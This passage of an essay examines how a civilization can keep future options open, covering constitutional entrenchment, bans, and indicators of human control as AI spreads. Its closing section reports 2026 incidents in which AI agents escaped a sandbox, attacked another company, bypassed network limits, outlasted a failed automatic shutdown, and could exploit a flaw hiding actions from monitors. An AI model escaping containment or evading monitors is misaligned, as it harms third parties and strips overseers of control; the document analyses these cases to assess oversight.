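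Mill believed his reasons applied far beyond slavery. He thought people who make an agreement affecting nobody else should be able to release one another from it. He also cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that promises of personal service should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. But he thought Humboldt had overlooked people who plan their lives around a promise, and the children of a marriage. Mill's worry is stronger when a civilization accepts a permanent ruler, because it gives away the freedom of descendants who never agreed.

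In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster studied precommitment, in which people restrict their own later choices. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster was more doubtful about extending this idea to constitutions, because the people who write them usually bind others. The chapter title "Credible Commitment or Paternalism?" in *An Unamendable Constitution* (2018) reflects a similar doubt.

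The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional precommitment in a 1988 essay. He compared constitutional rules to grammar, which restricts how people speak but lets them say far more than they could without it. Similarly, a people needs rules about who votes and when before it can decide anything together. This argument supports entrenching elections and free speech, but it does little to support entrenching a tax rate, because later generations could govern themselves well without a fixed one.

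### Democracies that exclude their enemies

Karl Loewenstein, a German political scientist in exile, argued for "militant democracy" in 1937. Fascists were using free speech and elections to win power and then abolish both, so he wanted democracies to restrict fascists, for instance by banning party militias. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that unlimited tolerance would destroy tolerance. He opposed suppressing intolerant ideas while argument and public opinion could keep them in check, but claimed the right to suppress them if their followers rejected argument and turned to violence.

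Suppose voters can choose among ten political programmes, and one party would end elections if it won, leaving only its own programme. Banning that party leaves nine programmes. If p is the chance that it wins and carries out its plan, allowing it leaves 10 − 9p programmes on average. The ban therefore preserves more choice only if p is above one in nine, or about 11%.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used similar reasoning in 2017, when it declined to ban the far-right NPD. The court found the party's aims unconstitutional but saw no realistic chance that it would achieve them. It had banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. Waiting for proof of danger is risky, since a party strong enough to end democracy may be too strong to ban. But banning parties early invites abuse, because governing parties gain by exaggerating the threat from their rivals.

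### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions forbid amending certain provisions. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 742 national constitutions, past and present, and found such clauses in 212. The best known, in Germany's Basic Law of 1949, protects human dignity, democracy and the federal system. The drafters remembered the Enabling Act of 1933, which gave Hitler's dictatorship a legal appearance. Thomas Dehler, who later became justice minister, wanted the clause to deny any future dictatorship a "mask of legality", though he did not expect it to stop a revolution.

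A constitution can protect a few principles while leaving everything else open to change. German legislators have amended the unprotected parts of the Basic Law more than fifty times. Since 1814, Norway's constitution has forbidden amendments that contradict its spirit, yet it is among the easier constitutions to amend, according to Pew's index.

Portugal's 1976 constitution protected far more, with 15 unamendable items that included collective ownership of the main means of production and democratic planning of the economy. After the country joined the European Communities in 1986, its politicians found these commitments too restrictive and amended the list. Such clauses can do little against a determined ruler. Albania's 1925 constitution, for example, made the republican form of government unamendable, but President Ahmet Zogu declared himself king in 1928 and introduced a new constitution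 that made the monarchy unamendable.

Lawyers disagree about Portugal's method of first removing the protection and then changing what it protected. Critics call it a fraud on the constitution. Defenders reply that without a legal route, people who want change will have to discard the whole constitution, as countries often do when amendment is hard.

### A vulnerable world

New technology may create options that a civilization cannot safely leave open to everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invented it, and people cannot uninvent it. As his main example, he imagines physicists in the 1930s discovering that anyone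 could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require states to cooperate, and some people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom thinks such people may number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 in a population of 8 billion. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

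The closures Bostrom considers range from mild to extreme. For some biological dangers, a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for everyone, so nobody would need their own machine. If the ingredients of a weapon were everywhere, states might have to watch everybody all the time. He imagines compulsory cameras and microphones worn around the neck, with software that alerts human monitors to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Surveillance at home would not stop states from attacking one another, so he thinks some dangers would also require strong global governance.

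These measures could themselves destroy future choice. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology took over a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better alternative. He leaves open whether the benefits outweigh this risk. His argument gives a reason to build the capacity to close dangerous options, and the reason is stronger the more likely it is that some possible technology would, by default, destroy the civilization that invents it.

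### Settling space

Sending independent groups to other stars would let each develop in its own way, but it could also permanently end global coordination. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes, about one for every reachable galaxy, to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. Settlers might also find their systems easy to defend, for example by surrounding them with dust that would destroy fast-moving attackers. If so, the first arrivals could keep their claims indefinitely.

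Dispersal protects against local disasters. If each of ten settlements has an independent 1% chance of collapsing in a century, the chance that all ten collapse is 1 in 10²⁰. But if each has a 1% chance of doing something that destroys all the others, the chance of total destruction is 9.6%, and with a hundred settlements it is 63%. This risk depends on whether star systems are easy to defend. If they are, the larger problem may be that nobody could stop a settlement from tyrannising its own people.

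### Objections to closing options

The most obvious objection is that whoever closes options gains power. In the ten-futures example, suppose the body that enforces the closure might seize control and leave only one future open. Over a century, the closure would still preserve more choice than doing nothing unless the chance of a seizure exceeded 56%. But this figure treats a lasting dictatorship as merely the loss of seven more futures. A closure that gave its enforcer less power would preserve more choice.

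Protection is hard to separate from control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that AI surveillance could catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup, but could also help authoritarian governments find dissenters. A civilization can reduce the risk of abuse by having different people choose and enforce the bans, and by making irreversible steps harder to approve than reversible ones.

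Emergency closures also tend to outlast the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents renewed the emergency for more than four decades. When the danger passes after 20 years, a closure meant to be temporary leaves 9.0 futures if it ends on time and 7.2 if it never ends, while doing nothing leaves 7.5. The closure is therefore worth the risk unless it has more than an 83% chance of becoming permanent. That chance matters more if the government can use its emergency powers to close other options too.

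A third complaint is that a permanent ban on lock-in is itself a lock-in. This is correct under the definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, because the ban would make some long-run outcomes much less likely. Making the ban easy to repeal would not solve the problem, since a majority could then repeal it and install a permanent ruler.

Banning some options can preserve choice overall, because some lock-ins close much more than others. If one of ten possible constitutions would forbid all later change, banning it leaves nine options, while adopting it leaves one. Finnveden and colleagues also argue that some stability may be needed to keep bad values from ever taking over. A society with a fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years and more than 99.99% within ten thousand.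 A civilization that bans nothing is therefore unlikely to keep its options open forever.

This reply does not make the ban neutral, because the ban still denies a permanent theocracy to anyone who wants one. People can also be wrong about which principles keep a society open, as Portugal's constitution-makers arguably were about economic planning. Finnveden and colleagues add that protecting open institutions might require some of the same procedures as locking in particular values.

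### Designing closures that do less harm

| Design | Problem it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause, which ends a closure on a set date | Closures that continue by default | Legislators can keep renewing it, or let a vital ban lapse |
| Narrow ban on absorbing states | Officials stretching a ban to cover things they dislike | It may miss dangers that nobody foresaw |
| Closure that people can reopen by a demanding procedure | Permanent mistakes about what to ban | A lasting majority can still choose disaster |

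In 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Such a sunset clause forces legislators to decide again but does not guarantee that they will let a measure end. The US Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act of 2001. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020.

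Sunset clauses are unsuitable for bans on anything that would do irreversible harm if it happened even once. Suppose a ban on a doomsday weapon expires every 20 years and each renewal has a 2% chance of failing. Over fifty renewals, the chance of at least one failure is 64%. A narrow ban that stays in force until people deliberately repeal it is safer.

A demanding repeal procedure can still let people correct a mistake. Suppose a panic produces a majority for repeal in 5% of years, and the law requires two votes ten years apart. If panics occur independently, the chance that both votes fall in panic years is 0.25%, while a lasting majority would wait only ten years. The same principle could apply to treaties that AI systems enforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such treaties might bind countries indefinitely even if all of them came to regret it. Following Mill,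 the signatories could include a clause that lets them release one another if nobody else depends on the treaty for protection.

A justified closure should meet five conditions:

1. Using the option would irreversibly remove many others. People's dislike of the option is not enough.
2. There is a real chance that someone will use it, whether through malice, accident or a passing enthusiasm.
3. The closure would substantially reduce that chance, and no narrower or shorter closure would do nearly as well.
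4. Those who enforce the closure cannot use it to entrench themselves or to close unrelated options.
5. People can reopen it if the reasons for it prove wrong, through a procedure slow enough to outlast a panic.

Monitored DNA synthesis could meet all of these conditions. Portugal's clause on economic planning did not meet them, because if voters had chosen a market economy, later voters could still have returned to planning. Universal surveillance would probably fail too, since whoever ran it could watch their opponents. A pause on interstellar settlement is harder to judge. It would keep coordination possible while people agreed on rules, and they could end it later. But Finnveden and colleagues list stopping others from settling space among the ways a dominant institution could protect its own power, so people would need to be able to remove whoever enforced the pause.

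## Indicators of who makes the decisions as AI spreads

People can reopen a closed option, or remove whoever keeps it closed, only while they still make the important decisions. AI could change who makes those decisions without anyone amending a constitution or cancelling an election. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how formal authority could persist after people's influence has disappeared. It defines the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence. A low score for present influence is therefore a warning sign of lock-in, but not proof of it.

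### What a good indicator must do

A good indicator tracks one named component of retained choice, because an index that averaged several could stay level even if the number of independent decision-makers fell while laws became easier to repeal.

An indicator should also change before the loss is complete. Whether a country holds elections is a poor early warning, because by the time a government cancels them, voters may have no way to object.

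Finally, an indicator should be hard to change without changing what it measures. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every loan, and a bank hires one clerk to approve 2,000 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day. The clerk has about 14 seconds for each, but the bank can report that a person made every decision.

Counting how often people overrule the AI would reveal more, but a falling rate can have two explanations. If managers overruled 30% of recommendations five years ago and overrule 1% now, they may have stopped checking, or the AI may have improved. An outside auditor could test this by mixing 50 flawed recommendations in with the real ones each year. If managers caught 40 of them five years ago and catch 10 now, they are checking less well, whether or not the AI has improved.

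### The Gradual Disempowerment metrics

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people influence economies, states and cultures by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need their work. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, even if no AI system ever seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics to detect this but give no values for the four below.

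| Metric | Component it bears on | Where figures could come from | How it could worsen without loss of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Reversibility, since giving up AI would cost more | National accounts, if statisticians separated AI from other capital | People choose to work less and direct the AI systems that replace them |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI makes | Course correction | Company records of who proposed, checked and could reverse each decision | Directors delegate decisions that they can easily take back |
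| Share of widely consumed content that people make | Range of reachable futures | Samples of popular work, if researchers can tell who made it | AI translates human authors into many more languages |
| Complexity of legislation | Course correction | Published statutes | Legislators replace a vague law with detailed protections |

Only the first and last could start from records that governments already publish. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to notice. But the fall would not show whether the income had gone to the owners of AI or to landlords. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. That spending could differ greatly from the value of what AI produces.

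Citizens can also lose political influence while economic measures hold steady. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays citizens everything they have lost in wages. Household spending stays at its current level of about 70% of US GDP, but citizens now rely on the state for that income, and the state no longer relies on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from the economy to the state. It would show up as a fall in the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on people's earnings, though that share could also fall harmlessly, for instance if a country replaced income tax with a carbon tax.

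Political influence may depend less on work than the argument implies. Politicians compete for retired people's votes, and Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues. But retired people live among workers whom the state still needs, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Neither case shows what would happen if a state needed hardly any workers.

Measuring the complexity of laws can also mislead, because statutes can get simpler while citizens understand less of what governs them. This would happen if a legislature replaced a hundred-page act with one page that let an agency's AI system write the rules.

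Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's role in security forces. This may matter more than anything in the table, because soldiers who can refuse an order are one of the last checks on a ruler. Governments are also likely to keep it secret.

### Concentration of political power

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, uses ratings from thousands of experts to measure democracy. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the share of the world's people living in autocracies rose from 50% in 2005 to 74% at the end of 2025. The share living in liberal democracies fell from 17% to 7%, and the number of countries becoming more autocratic rose from 12 to 44.

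Population shares can jump when one large country crosses a threshold. The United States, with 343 million people, is no longer classified as a liberal democracy in the latest data, and that change accounts for about four of the ten percentage points. Averages of the index avoid such jumps, but they depend on how much weight each country gets.

| Weighting | Peak | Fall from peak by 2025 | When the level was last this low |
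|---|---|---|---|
| Every country equal | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Not in the past 50 years |

The GDP-weighted average can fall even when no country becomes less free. Suppose a democracy scoring 0.8 and an autocracy scoring 0.1 have economies of equal size, so the average is 0.45. If the autocracy's economy doubles, the average drops to 0.33, even if its people have more choice in their daily lives. Similarly, the population-weighted average falls if autocracies have more births.

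Our World in Data (2022, last updated April 2026) concludes that the leading measures of democracy all show a recent decline, but that the decline is limited and its extent uncertain.

The full index combines several components of retained choice, so its separate scores are more useful as warnings. In the United States, the score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century, while the scores for elections held steady. An early indicator should fall like this, while voters can still respond. Governments would find the score hard to game because experts rate how institutions behave as well as what the law says. But experts can share a bias, and a legislature might score lower because it found less to investigate.

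These figures are relevant to the effect of AI because a president who faces few checks today would also face few when replacing officials with AI systems, but none of the figures measures that effect.

### Concentration of computing power

Whoever controls the chips that run advanced AI has some power over who can use it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how many chips the largest companies own, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 25% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

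Meta owned about 10%, which leaves 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The effective number of owners (1 divided by the sum of squared shares) must be below 8.6, the value it would have if those three had equal shares and countless small owners held everything outside the top five.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models, do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates of chip use for December 2025.

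| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

These medians give an effective number of 4.5 developers, or 4.1 if Google DeepMind is at the top of its interval. The effective number could not have exceeded five, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only these five US companies. Adding another developer the size of SpaceXAI would raise it to 5.2. The estimates also depend on whether to count chips that cloud companies use to run a developer's models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says this choice could change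 some estimates by 10–25%.

The five are not fully independent either. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Google, a competitor, and has agreed to rent an entire data centre from SpaceXAI. If the decisions of every pair of developers had a correlation of 0.3, the effective number would fall from 4.5 to 2.2. The 0.3 is an invented figure. Estimating the real correlation would require a record of decisions in which one company's choice could have constrained another's.

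The five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but that may not last. In an illustration that Epoch AI itself calls naive, two developers start with a combined 20%, grow a third faster than the world total, and hold about 80% within five years. The effective number of users could then be at most 3.1.

The effective number could also fall because one company made a better product. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its users, so its share grows when more people choose ChatGPT, and they may be free to switch back. A company could raise the number without giving up any control, by splitting into five subsidiaries with the same owner.

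Counting frontier models would be even easier to game, since a developer can release ten near-identical versions of one model. Counting developers avoids that problem but misses open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run. Epoch AI describes such models, including DeepSeek's, as not too far behind in quality. People could therefore have more choice with two leading developers and good open-weight models than with five leading developers and no good open-weight models.

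### Shrinking diversity of ideas

Even if AI systems had many different owners and developers, a civilization would retain little choice if everyone who used those systems came to think alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this could happen through a feedback loop. A language model learns opinions from people and repeats them to its users, and developers then train the next version on what those users say.

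In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which combines everybody's stated beliefs. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count the same evidence twice. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if

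(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

and fail to do so if the product is above 1. In their numerical runs with a product of 1.1, the group always became confident of a false value.

The product is the factor by which a belief's weight changes each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. At 0.9, a belief has 0.5% of its original weight after 50 rounds. At 1.1, it has 117 times its original weight, and early errors outweigh new measurements because those arrive at a steady rate.

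With 100 people, lock-in requires both weights to be only slightly above 0.1. It therefore seems almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users, unless the AI gives each person less weight as their number grows. If it treats their beliefs like a poll and gives each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, so lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to scale down their trust in this way. Their human–AI model also leaves out conversations between people, and they say it is an open question how fact-checking would affect the loop.

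They then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had learned its views from the agents. In one run, opinions that had started in two opposing camps were almost identical after 200 rounds. On all four topics, the agents' opinions ended near one extreme of the range.

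These simulations show that the loop can work in ordinary language, but they are weak evidence about people. A hundred copies of one model share its tendencies, so they may converge more readily than a hundred humans would. The agents also received no new evidence about the topics, and such evidence might have made their views diverge again.

For evidence from real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts, grouped them into a hierarchy of increasingly broad clusters, and focused on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion.

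The main measure, lineage diversity, depends on the size of the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts. Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If that cluster is always the whole tree, the concepts are unrelated and diversity is 1. If it always contains a thousand concepts, diversity is 0.5, because the scale is logarithmic. If the concepts are identical, diversity is 0.

They tested two predictions:

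- Diversity falls over time. It did among users of GPT-4, but it rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo.
- The trend turns downwards when a new version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. It did at all three switches with enough data, although one of the three results depended on the choice of measure.

The second test is more informative because most other influences change gradually and would not cause a sudden change in trend on the day of a switch. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for user identity. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

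Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as "partially supporting" their hypothesis and say they are not certain why diversity dropped. What people type to a chatbot may also differ from what they believe. Diversity in WildChat would fall if many students asked about the same assigned essay, or if good evidence persuaded people to abandon a false belief. A better indicator would come from asking a fixed panel of people for their views on the same questions each year and noting whether new evidence still changed their minds.

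### Shared errors

Qiu and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who used language models lost some diversity of opinion, or working with AI amplified people's biases. They caution that much of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories. Whether different models make the same mistakes matters more for course correction. If they do, five governments that each consult a different model are little better protected than if they all consulted the same one.

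Researchers can measure how correlated AI models' errors are by giving the models the same questions with known answers. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1%. If both are wrong on 6%, their errors have a correlation of 0.56. Five equally powerful bodies relying on five models with that correlation between each pair would count as about 1.5 independent bodies.

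But this correlation can rise as the models improve. Suppose better versions are each wrong on only 2% of questions, all of them hard ones, and both are wrong on 1.5%. The correlation rises to 0.74 and the effective number falls to 1.3, even though the models fail together a quarter as often as before. An indicator should therefore report the rate of joint errors alongside the correlation. It should also use questions that developers have not seen, because they could otherwise train their models on the answers.

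### Ceding judgement to chatbots

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked through 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that people were handing their judgement to the chatbot. AI models rated each relevant conversation from none to severe on three risks: that the chatbot might distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values.

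Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software. The figure was about 5% for society and culture, which is probably the topic closest to what people do as citizens.

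Most of these are risks rather than observed harms. In 0.018% of conversations, there were signs that a user had taken a step they did not endorse, such as sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. The true rate could be higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, particularly after May 2025. They do not know why, though the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users rated the conversations with this risk more favorably than average, so a company that trained its chatbot only to please users could make the problem worse.

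Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, worked at Anthropic. This gave them data that outsiders rarely see, but the company was also measuring its own product with its own models. The models' ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a program that rated every case "mild" would meet it on all but the severe cases.

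The indicator could worsen without any loss of choice. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone is not always harmful, and that someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing power. A person who asks a chatbot which treatment to choose might gain options if the advice is good and they could still refuse it.

The indicator could also improve while people lost influence. These ratings depend on users asking questions such as "what should I do?" If people let AI agents manage their money, correspondence and votes without consulting them first, there would be fewer such conversations to rate. Researchers would then need to study what the agents did, how often their owners checked, and whether anyone could still do the tasks without AI.

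## Indicators of whether AI deployment can be stopped or reversed

People who have handed many decisions to AI keep their other options only if they can take those decisions back. To do so, somebody must detect a problem, somebody must have the authority to stop the system, the stop must work, and the people who relied on the system must be able to cope with losing it.

A failure at any stage prevents the correction. If the four stages are independent and each works 90% of the time, a correction succeeds 66% of the time. If one of them works only 10% of the time, the success rate falls to 7%, although the average of the four scores is still 70%. Researchers should therefore report each stage separately. Several AI systems were stopped in 2026, some by their developer's choice and others by government order, and these cases tested different stages.

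### Nine days to trace an attack

On the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, a digital environment meant to have no internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents escaped and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and contained it itself. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one likely reason for the delay. The company had concentrated its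 monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so the monitors did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI then quickly stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, as Fortune (2026) reported.

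Detection time is a useful indicator, but it can be measured only for incidents that somebody has found. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an agent that got round restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, which the authorities did not hear about until September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

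A developer that searches its records for old incidents will report longer detection times than one that never looks. To avoid rewarding developers for not looking, auditors could stage harmless escapes at random times and record how many the monitors catch and how quickly.

### A shutdown that failed

In August, OpenAI introduced a rule for its most serious alerts. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

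On 20 September, a model in training got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. Someone stopped the run manually about two and a half hours later. If the August rule applied to this alert, staff took five times as long as it allowed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) adds that the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped.

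Detection time had therefore fallen from nine days to 15 minutes, but the ability to act had not improved as much. The confusion also suggests a problem with authority, since staff who knew they had to stop the run could have done so by hand immediately.

Developers could estimate how often shutdowns fail by testing them regularly, since one failure is not enough to establish a rate. A developer would need about 300 successful tests in a row to be 95% confident that a shutdown fails less than 1% of the time. Some of the tests would have to use large training runs, because a method that stops a small job on one machine may not stop a job spread over thousands.

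After the incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. A developer can discard a model but cannot always undo what the model did. In some of the earlier incidents, OpenAI's agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images, and stopping the agents would not retrieve any copies that strangers had saved.

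| | Pause after the July attack | Delay of the Astra model | September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the problem | About nine days | A few days of evaluations | 15 minutes |
| Time from detection to action | Some research runs stopped at once, training in late July | About a day | About two and a half hours for the run, longer for the wider pause |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
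| What continued | Customer products, other research, smaller training runs | Training and evaluations that met stricter security rules | Work on less capable models |
| What resumed | Most training after two weeks, the largest run on 28 August | OpenAI judged the model fit for release by 1 September | Training on 1 October, except for the model involved |

### What a voluntary pause can test

These pauses are evidence that a leading developer can interrupt some of its most valuable work and later resume it, despite having competitors. OpenAI says its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. At that rate, a developer that skips monitoring can do about 20% more work than a rival that has the same computing power but monitors everything. Competition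 therefore gives developers a reason to abandon such safeguards unless their rivals adopt them too.

AI companies that agree to slow down together face a legal risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. TechSpot reports that this has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

The pauses are much weaker evidence of whether a society could stop a developer that wanted to continue, because OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when to restart. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI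 had "voluntarily informed" the government of the delay. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had concluded that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI made that judgment under the Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities.

People outside the company also had little chance to object when training restarted, because OpenAI resumed it on 1 October and announced this only on 23 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That counts from the day of the incident, although OpenAI's incident report says it decided on the wider pause afterwards.

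During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape and reach the internet, and the company says it then closed these routes. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. A good indicator of outside authority would be the share of restarts that need an independent body's approval.

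Voluntary pauses have the same selection problem as attempts to repeal laws, because companies pause when continuing looks harmful to them. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company's systems has its own reasons to stop, but it would have no such reason to withdraw a popular product that slowly reduced its users' influence over politics.

### An order that took a product offline

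OpenAI's pauses mostly affected its own research, whereas a US government order led to the withdrawal of models already in use. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The company therefore suspended both models for everyone.

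The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

The order worked faster than most laws could, but it relied on export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. It affected American users only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans, even if the model was harming them. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

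A power this fast can itself threaten future choice, because a government could use it to deny a tool to its opponents. According to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company has an obvious interest in rules that limit the government, but an indicator of authority should still record how quickly an order takes effect, whether it needs published reasons, and whether a court can overturn it.

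### Legal powers in the European Union

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission began enforcing the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

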